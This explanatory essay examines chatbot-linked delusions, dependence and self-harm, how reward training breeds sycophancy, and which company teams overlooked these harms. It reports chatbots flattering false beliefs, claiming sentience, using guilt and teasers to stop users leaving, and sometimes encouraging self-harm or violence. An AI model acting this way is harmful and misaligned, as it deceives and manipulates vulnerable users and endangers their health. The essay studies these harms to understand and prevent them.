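# Psychological harm from chatbots and the question of which safety team was responsible

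## What are these harms, and which teams could have handled them?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Replika are built on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing plausibly. Many people use them for homework, code and search, and many also talk to them about their private lives, sometimes for hours a day. Between 2023 and 2025, reports accumulated of users who suffered psychological harm during long relationships with chatbots. The harms were delusions, dependence and self-harm.

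A delusion is a fixed belief that does not give way to contrary evidence. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a corporate recruiter in Toronto who read in ChatGPT's replies that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and that he should warn national security agencies. The press calls such cases "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis also involves hallucinations, disorganised speech and trouble functioning, so *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "delusions" instead, which names a single symptom. "AI-associated delusions" are delusions that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use, without specifying how much the chatbot contributed. A delusional spiral is a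 long exchange in which user and chatbot strengthen each other's commitment to the false belief.

Dependence, or emotional reliance, is attachment to a chatbot that displaces other relationships or harms the user's life. It appeared early among users of companion apps, which are sold mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to. When the companion app Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. The best-known case of self-harm is that of Adam Raine, a California teenager who talked with ChatGPT about suicide in the weeks before he took his life in April 2025.

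One person can suffer all three. Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 users, one of whom believed that the chatbot was sentient, declared love for it, felt watched, and died by suicide while messaging it. Such cases often involve sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

### How developers make and release a chatbot

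Developers build a chatbot in stages, and different staff are responsible for different stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually start with pretraining, in which they feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet suited to any particular use. They then fine-tune the model on a narrower set of examples. For ChatGPT, these are ideal responses written by people or existing models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

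Reinforcement learning comes next and shapes much of a chatbot's personality. The model produces responses to a prompt, reward signals score each response, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely. OpenAI combines many signals: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals affects how the chatbot behaves, so a developer can end up with a flattering chatbot even if nobody asked for one.

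*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method is limited because raters can judge only individual responses. A warm, agreeable reply tends to score well, but the score doesn't measure how several hundred such replies affect one person over a month.

The developer then adds a chat window, memory, content filters and other components to the model, and tests the result. In spring 2025, OpenAI staff ran candidate models on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Experienced model designers also talked with the models at length, in what the company called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations followed. For the most capable models, these included tests of whether the model would help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, along with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

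Some of these checks were launch-blocking evaluations, tests that a model must pass before release, while OpenAI only recorded the results of others. The blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. The company also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, and it used its measures of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. For big launches, it published the results in a system card, a developer's public report on a model's safety testing.

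The last step before general release was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave different users different versions of the product and compared what they did. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used each version.

### What each group examined

Five groups were each arguably responsible for handling these harms. The table is a simplified summary of each group's main habit in the years when the harms emerged.

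| Group | What it examined | Whom or what it expected to cause harm | Over what span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | A message or an account | A user who abuses the product | One message, or an account's record of violations |
| Alignment research | A model | The model itself, above all a more capable future one | A test session, with an eye to the coming years |
| Model behaviour staff | A model's tone and personality | Faults in training | Hands-on sessions before a launch |
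| Product team | Usage figures and ratings | A version that people like less | Hours to months, averaged over many users |
| Outside clinicians | A person | Illness and circumstances | Weeks to years |

Trust and safety teams find and stop abuse of a product, such as fraud, child sexual abuse material and banned content, usually by classifying messages and acting on accounts. Nothing in how the field describes itself rules out helping a user who is losing touch with reality. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, interviewed 47 practitioners and cite one definition that covers any team protecting users from "harmful and unwanted experiences". Some practitioners also had relevant training. Of the 27 who mentioned what they had studied, six named social work or psychology, compared with five who named computer science.

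At OpenAI the work was narrower. The Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, written after an interview with Dave Willner, then the head of that team, describes the job as dealing with bad behaviour, bad actors and adversarial users. In an undated advertisement for trust and safety analysts, OpenAI likewise sought people to act against "bad actors". The remedies suit that kind of user. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a small team that reviews the conversations of users who plan to hurt others and can ban their accounts. A ban makes sense against a fraudster, but it may further harm someone who regards the chatbot as their closest friend. Ifländer and colleagues cite studies in which users of companion systems grieved over model updates and shutdowns much as people grieve over a human relationship.

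Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and much of it is aimed at future systems that could deceive people or escape control. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says its alignment team works on the risks of AI models, including future ones. Alignment researchers usually study a model in tests, and seldom in conversations with particular customers. The field did cover sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace a warning about "sycophant models" to a researcher in 2021, and Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022. But such a test measures how readily a model agrees with people, so it can't show which users are agreeing with the model in return, or for how many weeks they have done so.

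The staff who shape a chatbot's tone and personality worked most directly on the cause of these harms. At OpenAI, this was the Model Behavior team, which had roughly 14 researchers according to *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*, Ammon News' reprint of a TechCrunch report. The team evaluated a new model partly by talking with it and judging how it felt. This can reveal excessive flattery, but it is a poor way to learn how flattery affects people, because a professional tester doesn't experience it as a lonely user would in the sixth week of a conversation.

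The product team worked from usage figures. According to Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track, among other things, how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. By April 2025 the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. By that measure, a man who returns every day to work on a formula he believes will change the world looks the same as a satisfied customer.

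Clinicians start from the person and know what a developing delusion looks like, but they saw little of what the chatbot said. Moore and colleagues found two earlier clinical studies of chatbots and delusions, neither of which analysed the patients' transcripts. One was a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Companies brought clinicians in as advisers. In August 2025, OpenAI reported working with more than 90 physicians. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported work with more than 170 mental-health experts. These clinicians could advise on how a model should respond, but OpenAI decided what to release.

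### The user who means no harm

OpenAI gave a good example of the difficulty in August 2025. A user enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they can drive around the clock because they realised, after two nights without sleep, that they are invincible. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might not recognise this as dangerous and might subtly reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity.

The user has broken no rule and isn't trying to trick anyone, so a trust and safety analyst has no violation to act on. The model has not schemed or resisted control, and its tone is friendly and interested, much as its designers wanted. If the user stays up a third night talking, the usage figures rise. No psychiatrist is reading the conversation, though one would probably worry at once about the user's combination of sleeplessness and grandiosity.

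Psychological harm is harder to detect when it develops over time. The Microsoft paper *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the attacks that most monitoring of long conversations aims to catch. An attack has an adversary, a clear criterion of success and an identifiable point of failure, all of which psychological harm may lack. Such harm can build up gradually, without bad intent from anyone. A long run of affectionate or flattering replies may be harmful even if each one would be harmless alone. The harm also depends on facts about the user that the monitoring system does not have.

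Tests that score only a model's first reply will therefore miss a lot. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, includes 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply was clean and the first violation came later. The conversations in the harm cases are much longer and can run to thousands of messages. A problem can also span separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look ordinary until it is read alongside signs of distress in an earlier conversation.

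The tools of the time could have detected slow harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a technique that summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate. Staff had used it to look for attackers, and the company's example is automated influence operations.

Akpinar and colleagues have since shown one way to apply such tools to the chatbot. Their system looks for eight behaviours in its replies rather than for harm itself. These include claiming to be conscious, presenting itself as better than human company, and promising to agree with the user whatever happens. A lightweight classifier screens every reply and passes the doubtful ones to a language model to judge. On a test set, 86% of the system's flags were correct and it found 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. A single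 person labelled the test set, the replies came from synthetic conversations, and the system did worst on claims to have emotions. The results are evidence that a company can count warning signs at scale, but not that the count predicts which users will be harmed.

Self-harm fits the argument less well than delusion and dependence. A reply that helps someone plan suicide is dangerous by itself, and a filter that reads one message at a time can in principle block it. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions, and it had classifiers to block replies that did. A responsible group and a rule existed, but the safeguards failed anyway, partly because the classifiers rated some content as less severe than it was, and partly because the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer.

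### Different companies, different lines

Companies had no standard way of dividing this work between teams. At Anthropic, one Safeguards team writes the usage policy, advises on training, tests models before release, runs the classifiers and acts on accounts. Its framework for thinking about harm lists psychological harm beside physical and economic harm, and in December 2025 Anthropic named the same team as the lead on emotional-support conversations, including suicide and sycophancy. But the company introduces the team's work mainly as preventing misuse. xAI, the developer of Grok, had far fewer people for this work. It listed three staff for safety research and model safeguards and one for product safety in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The Chinese developer Zhipu declined to answer that question, and OpenAI replied that it had "multiple teams".

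At OpenAI, "trust and safety" covered work in several places. After Willner left in July 2023, the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three groups, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a short news item relaying a report by The Information. Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Superalignment on controlling AI more capable than humans, and Preparedness on assessing the safety of the underlying models. None of these descriptions mentions the user's state of mind.

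OpenAI kept reorganizing these teams. It dissolved Superalignment, and in August 2025 it moved Model Behavior into the larger group that trains models after pretraining. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety panel of OpenAI's board, described a later structure when he testified in the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a news item on his testimony, lists separate groups for safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations. OpenAI eventually assigned mental health and teen safety to the model policy team, according to its undated job page *Model Policy Manager*.

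Kolter's four-member panel sat above all these groups and can halt a release. According to Fortune (2025), which carried an Associated Press interview with him, the possible grounds include a chatbot that hurts people's mental health. The interview dates from November 2025, after the worst publicity, and does not establish that the panel had looked at such harm earlier.

### Nobody in charge, or people overruled

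There are two competing explanations for these facts. One is that each group did its own job reasonably well, but no group's job covered the harm. One piece of evidence for this is that OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance in spring 2025, but their work was not yet part of the checks before a release.

The rival explanation is that people knew and were overruled, chiefly because companies put growth first. Around 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found some of the answers disturbing. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT even though members of Model Behavior thought it felt off.

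The difference may matter less to a court than to a company trying to reform itself. In product liability law, a design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, and a product can have one no matter which department overlooked it. The two explanations also overlap. Not assigning a risk to any team can itself be a decision about money and staff, and a manager can easily overrule a warning that no test or rule supports. Telling them apart requires finding out, in each case, whether a warning reached someone who could stop a release or change a target, and what that person weighed against it.

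## How can a chatbot strengthen a delusion or create dependence?

We need to understand how the harm happens to judge what a company should have noticed. The usual account starts with training, which rewards the kinds of replies people rate highly, including agreement. When a user later brings a belief to the chatbot, it affirms the belief and builds on it. The belief then stays in the conversation and influences later replies. There is decent evidence for most of these steps separately, but much less that the whole sequence ends in a delusion.

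### From raters' taste to a chatbot's habit

The data that developers train on reflects raters' preference for agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that people in Anthropic's preference data were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Users showed the same preference in the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), where they discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic model or a less flattering one. They trusted the sycophantic model more, thought its responses were better and said they were more likely to return to it, although it made them less willing to repair the conflict.

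In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how training turns people's preference for agreement into a chatbot's habit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it predicts how much people will like an answer. They then use its scores as the reward when training the chatbot. In an idealised version of this training, the probability of an answer with score *r* is multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(β*r*), where β measures how strongly training favours high scores. Agreement with false beliefs therefore increases whenever the average of e^(β*r*) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

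Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 30% of its replies, and every agreeing reply scores one point higher than every correction. With β set to 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model then agrees 54% of the time. With β set to 2, it agrees 76% of the time. But if the model had initially agreed in only 1% of replies, training with β set to 1 would raise that to just under 3%. The danger is therefore greatest where the model's replies were already mixed, which is probably common with personal or speculative claims that have no textbook answer.

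Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derive a remedy, a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop training from increasing it, so a developer can reward what people like without accepting all the flattery that comes with it. A preference for flattery can also enter training through users' ratings, as it did when OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down in April 2025.

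### From one reply to a long conversation

A user can trigger this habit in a model just by stating a view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a study in which researchers added a wrong answer to a question, using a sentence such as "I believe the answer is X." Across seven families of models, the responses agreed with the wrong answer 64% of the time on average.

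A chatbot can also add to a belief as well as agree with it. A search engine can only find existing pages, but a chatbot can write new support on demand, such as a name for the user's theory, a list of its applications, or a reason why experts have overlooked it. The user may then adopt these additions and ask about them.

The additions stay in the conversation. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Technological folie à deux* that the language model receives the entire conversation so far each time it writes a reply, often along with the user's standing instructions and stored memories from other chats. It then generates a plausible continuation of that text. After two hundred messages that treat the user's discovery as real, calling it nonsense may be a less plausible continuation than agreeing again.

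Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, tested whether the length of a conversation affects how chatbots reply. They took real chat histories from 18 people who had suffered delusions and other psychological harm, and had various models write the next reply. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, every 100 extra messages of history raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and of relationship-like behaviour, such as professing romantic feelings, by about 6. Replies that discouraged harm became rarer. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for how often earlier replies in the chat showed the same behaviour, so the model was not merely copying them. The scoring was rough, however, because another language model did it, with 78% accuracy in earlier checks against human judgements.

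### The arithmetic of being agreed with

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, partly explains why a sensible person would be persuaded by a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything. Under the rule, the new odds that a claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that they have found an important formula, or odds of 1 to 9. They also think the chatbot is twice as likely to affirm the claim if it is true than if it is false. Each affirming reply therefore doubles the odds, which reach 32 to 9 after five replies. If the user instead knew that the chatbot affirms all true claims and 90% of false ones, each affirming reply would multiply the odds by only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11.

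| Affirming replies | Belief if each reply doubles the odds | Belief if the user knows the chatbot affirms 90% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 11% |
| 2 | 31% | 12% |
| 3 | 47% | 13% |
| 4 | 64% | 14% |
| 5 | 78% | 16% |

Both users' arithmetic is correct, but the first overestimates how strongly an affirmation supports the belief and counts five replies from one agreeable source as five independent pieces of evidence. If the chatbot affirmed everything, its replies would provide no evidence, and belief should stay at 10% however long the conversation went on.

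### A formal model of the spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a fuller version of this argument and simulated it. Their user is an ideal Bayesian, who always revises beliefs exactly as the formula requires. The question is a yes-or-no matter, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the user starts out undecided at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

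1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot reports one piece. With a probability called π, it flatters the user by reporting whatever best supports the opinion they just voiced, even if it has to make this up. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
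4. The user updates their belief on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

A single report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so the user must receive twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones to go from 50% to 99% confidence in the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues called reaching 99% within 100 rounds a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

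Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial bot. They became significantly more common even when only one reply in ten was flattering, and the rate kept rising with π, the share of flattering replies, until it reached half of all conversations. At that extreme, the user learns nothing about the world and becomes certain of whichever opinion they happened to voice early on. The bot in this model has no goal of convincing anyone. Each flattering reply makes the user more likely to voice the same opinion again, so some users spiral into the truth and others into the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues also tried a bot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled people too, but less often at every level of π above zero.

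Making chatbots stick to the facts helped in the simulations, but flattery still raised the rate of catastrophic spirals, again even at one reply in ten. A factual bot can still flatter by choosing which facts to mention. With two pieces of evidence to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one supports a false opinion, compared with 40% for a piece picked at random. A user who voices that opinion to a fully sycophantic but factual bot will therefore hear more facts for it than against it.

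Warning the user helped more. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knew exactly how the bot flatters but not how often. Catastrophic spirals became much rarer, though they stayed significantly above the baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were flattering. Above 50%, the rate fell because the user can more easily notice constant flattery. The factual bot was more dangerous to a warned user than the bot that could make things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

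I would not make too much of the spirals that remain after a warning.

Probability theory implies that someone who starts undecided and correctly understands how the bot works will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the rates of flattery they consider possible. Chandra and colleagues answer that even small rates matter when a chatbot has so many users, and quote Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. Real users may also respond less to a warning than an ideal Bayesian would. Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter with the formula, came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him but kept spiralling.

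The model omits the friends, doctors and newspapers a user could consult, as well as loneliness, sleeplessness and the wish for the claim to be true. Its bot reports evidence on one fixed question, whereas a real chatbot can help a user invent a whole cosmology. Chandra and colleagues chose the settings arbitrarily. A simulated user who starts out sceptical spirals less often, but the pattern across conditions stays the same. They note that the model covers only belief, not the long hours of chatbot use and withdrawal from other people that often accompany delusion.

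### Does this happen to real people?

Batista and Griffiths tested a similar idea on 557 people, using a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds they told a chatbot their guess, said how confident they were and received another sequence. Many people start with a guess that is too narrow, such as "goes up by two". A sequence like 8, 10, 12 fits that guess, so it doesn't help them see that the guess is wrong.

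When the chatbot gave random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% did with the ordinary chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which sequences to choose. A chatbot told to confirm every guess had a similar result (8.4%) and inflated people's confidence to a similar degree. Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples, since 11.8% found the rule with a chatbot told to make them feel clever. The task took about five minutes and participants had no stake in the answer, so the experiment shows how agreeable evidence produces misplaced confidence, which is much less serious than a delusion.

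### Training a model to be warm

People turn to chatbots for comfort as well as answers, so developers have made them friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this affects the accuracy of their answers. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten responses and asked the models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

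The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

To check whether any retraining would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's general knowledge score dropped. A company that relied on these tests would have had no reason to hold back the warmer model.

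These results don't show that a kind chatbot has to be dishonest. Good therapists can disagree warmly, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on responses like those therapists give. The study also used a simpler training method than commercial developers do, and its questions had clear right answers, unlike most of what people discuss with a companion chatbot. But the finding about sadness is worrying because it means a warm model may be least reliable with the people who most need correction.

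### Keeping the user in the conversation

A person can become dependent on a chatbot without believing anything false, partly because it is always available and never rejects anyone. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that socially anxious people may therefore come to prefer it to human company, and so lose both the social practice that would help them recover and the friends who might question a strange idea.

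Some chatbots also pressure users to keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 short chats per app, each ending with a farewell. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the farewell used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at a secret, or describing physically holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never used these tactics, so an app can do without them. The audit can't show whether the other companies designed the messages on purpose.

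De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or a manipulative one. After the polite farewell, they stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other tactics also kept people chatting longer, but their effects were smaller.

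Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained many of the extra messages after the cruder tactics, as people wrote back to complain. Others replied out of politeness. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas (2026) reports that people who perceived manipulative intent were less drawn in by curiosity, so recognizing the tactic offers some protection. But the "one more thing" message made people no more inclined to quit the app or complain about it than a neutral goodbye did, so a company watching for unhappy customers might never notice a problem.

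Participants in these experiments had no existing relationship with the chatbot, and staying an extra minute and a half is not dependence. A second experiment found the same effect after 5 minutes of chat as after 15, which suggests that the tactic works without a bond. Whether it helps create one over months is unknown. The study shows that time spent in an app is a poor measure of whether people want to keep using it.

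### When illness and chatbot feed each other

Dohnány and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists or neuroscientists, combine these pieces into an account they call bidirectional belief amplification. A user with a paranoid suspicion looks for confirmation, as people generally do, and the chatbot adapts to the user's tone and provides it. The user becomes surer and writes messages that are more paranoid, which become part of the text that shapes the next reply. The user also grows more attached to the chatbot, which seems to be the only companion who understands, and sees less of anyone who might disagree.

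Dohnány and colleagues illustrated the loop with 300 simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other a chatbot. The simulated user opened by saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch. Over ten turns, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid message from the other. The simulation is weak evidence about people because no people took part and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The researchers also call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

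Their title refers to *folie à deux*, an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in the classic cases a person with psychosis passed a delusion to a healthy companion, and a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. The objection is fair as a point about diagnosis, but the feedback account can still hold, because it requires only that the chatbot's replies and the user's messages depend on each other.

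### Does the cause lie in the user?

People had delusions long before chatbots existed, and someone developing psychosis may well seek out a chatbot because it will keep responding for as long as they want to talk. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) notes that many of the people in reported cases had existing mental health conditions. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) quotes a Reddit user whose friend was already unwell, became psychotic over several months of using ChatGPT, and declared a mutual friend a prophet. We can't know what would have happened to that person without ChatGPT.

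Other cases fit the objection less well. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe, and cut ties with his family on ChatGPT's advice. Even his case is ambiguous, because he was already taking ketamine, which can cause psychotic symptoms, and took more when the chatbot advised it. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) reports harms such as emotional dependence and self-harm in both clinical and non-clinical groups. But *Rethinking AI Psychosis* points out that most of the known cases lack a reliable diagnosis, so counting how many of these people were healthy or ill provides little evidence.

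The formal models don't settle it either. They show that a person can become confident of something false without any fault in their reasoning. But an ideal Bayesian would change their mind given enough contrary evidence, while a person with a delusion does not. Flattery may explain how someone forms a strange belief better than it explains why they keep it when a spouse and a doctor object. Illness, isolation or lack of sleep could account for much of that persistence. Dohnány and colleagues mention one plausible link, which is that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, so the same affirming reply may persuade them more than it would other people.

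Vulnerability and the chatbot's behaviour are therefore compatible explanations. Fewer affirming replies may be enough to harm a vulnerable user, and the warmth study suggests that a user in distress may also receive more of them. The replies also depend on the model. When Moore, Mock and colleagues gave different models the same histories from troubled users, GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour about 50% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 16%. Nobody knows how many of those users would have stayed well with GPT-5.4, but the developer could have given them different replies.

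## How common and how serious are the harms?

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 what percentage of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning, or unusual attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a tiny percentage meant many people.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
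|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users showed signs of more than one problem, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. A weekly figure also understates how many people are affected over a year, because different people go through a crisis in different weeks.

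The estimates are uncertain because it is hard to count anything this rare. Suppose 7 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that catches six of those seven and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users would flag about 16 people, ten of them by mistake. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

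Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. A user who reveals a suicide plan and then calls a helpline on ChatGPT's advice counts the same as one whose plan ChatGPT encouraged. Among any 800 million people, some will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week, whether or not they use a chatbot. To find out whether ChatGPT's users are worse off, researchers would need the same measurement for similar people who don't use it, and OpenAI published no such comparison. Ordinary health surveys are a poor substitute because they ask people directly about their symptoms, often over a year, whereas OpenAI looked for signs in what people typed in one week.

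*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm, because it looks at whether a conversation could distort the user's picture of reality. The potential for this was severe in 0.076% of real conversations, and 0.048% contained evidence that a distortion had occurred. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 and 48,000 conversations a day. The number of people affected may be smaller, since one user in a delusional spiral may have many such conversations. Technical work such as software development made up about 40% of conversations and carried minimal risk, so the rates were higher among the rest.

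### What happens in severe cases

The most detailed evidence about severe cases comes from Moore and colleagues, who studied the chat logs of 19 users. Some of these users answered a public appeal for people harmed by chatbots, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

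The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient". Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. The threshold for a match was seven for most codes and nine for codes about harm. The researchers checked 560 messages by hand. After correcting for chance, agreement between Gemini and the human majority was 0.57, where 1 is perfect. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.61, so much of the uncertainty comes from the messages themselves.

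Moore and colleagues report sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, though the figure is more than 70% in a chart that averages across participants. Their definition is broad enough to include restating what the user has just said, which 36% of the messages did and which good listeners also do. The more worrying findings are that 37.5% of the messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and that 21% claimed or implied that the chatbot was sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages.

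Two researchers also read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56%. In about 10% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 17% of cases and encouraged the user in 33%, although one passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement as well. One man, who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, threatened to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards.

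Nobody applied the 28 codes to a comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Such users may receive just as much flattery, in which case the amount of flattery would not explain who becomes deluded. In the logs, conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to declare their love.

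*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined more cases in less depth. The cases came from a form on the Human Line Project's website, where people could report harm to themselves or to someone close to them. The form collected 237 responses between August 2025 and February 2026, of which 185 contained enough detail to analyse. The affected people wrote 95 of these, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Pairs of clinically experienced raters recorded what each account described.

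Delusions appeared in 102 of the 185 accounts. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 47 a belief that AI was conscious. The chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102, while only three of the 185 accounts mentioned a chatbot challenging a belief. The consequences were often serious: 105 accounts described isolation, 61 the breakdown of a relationship, 39 a hospital admission and 31 the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide. Symptoms had lasted a median of four months in the 84 accounts that gave a duration.

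We can't estimate from these accounts how common such harm is, because nobody knows how many people saw the form, or how many had similar experiences and never filled it in. The percentages describe people who believed that a chatbot had done harm and wanted to report it, and they vary with who wrote the account. Isolation appears in 84% of the accounts by other people but only 31% of those by the affected people, perhaps because relatives wrote about worse cases, or because people in a delusion often don't recognise what is happening to them. Moore and colleagues recruited through the same support group, so the two studies may include some of the same people.

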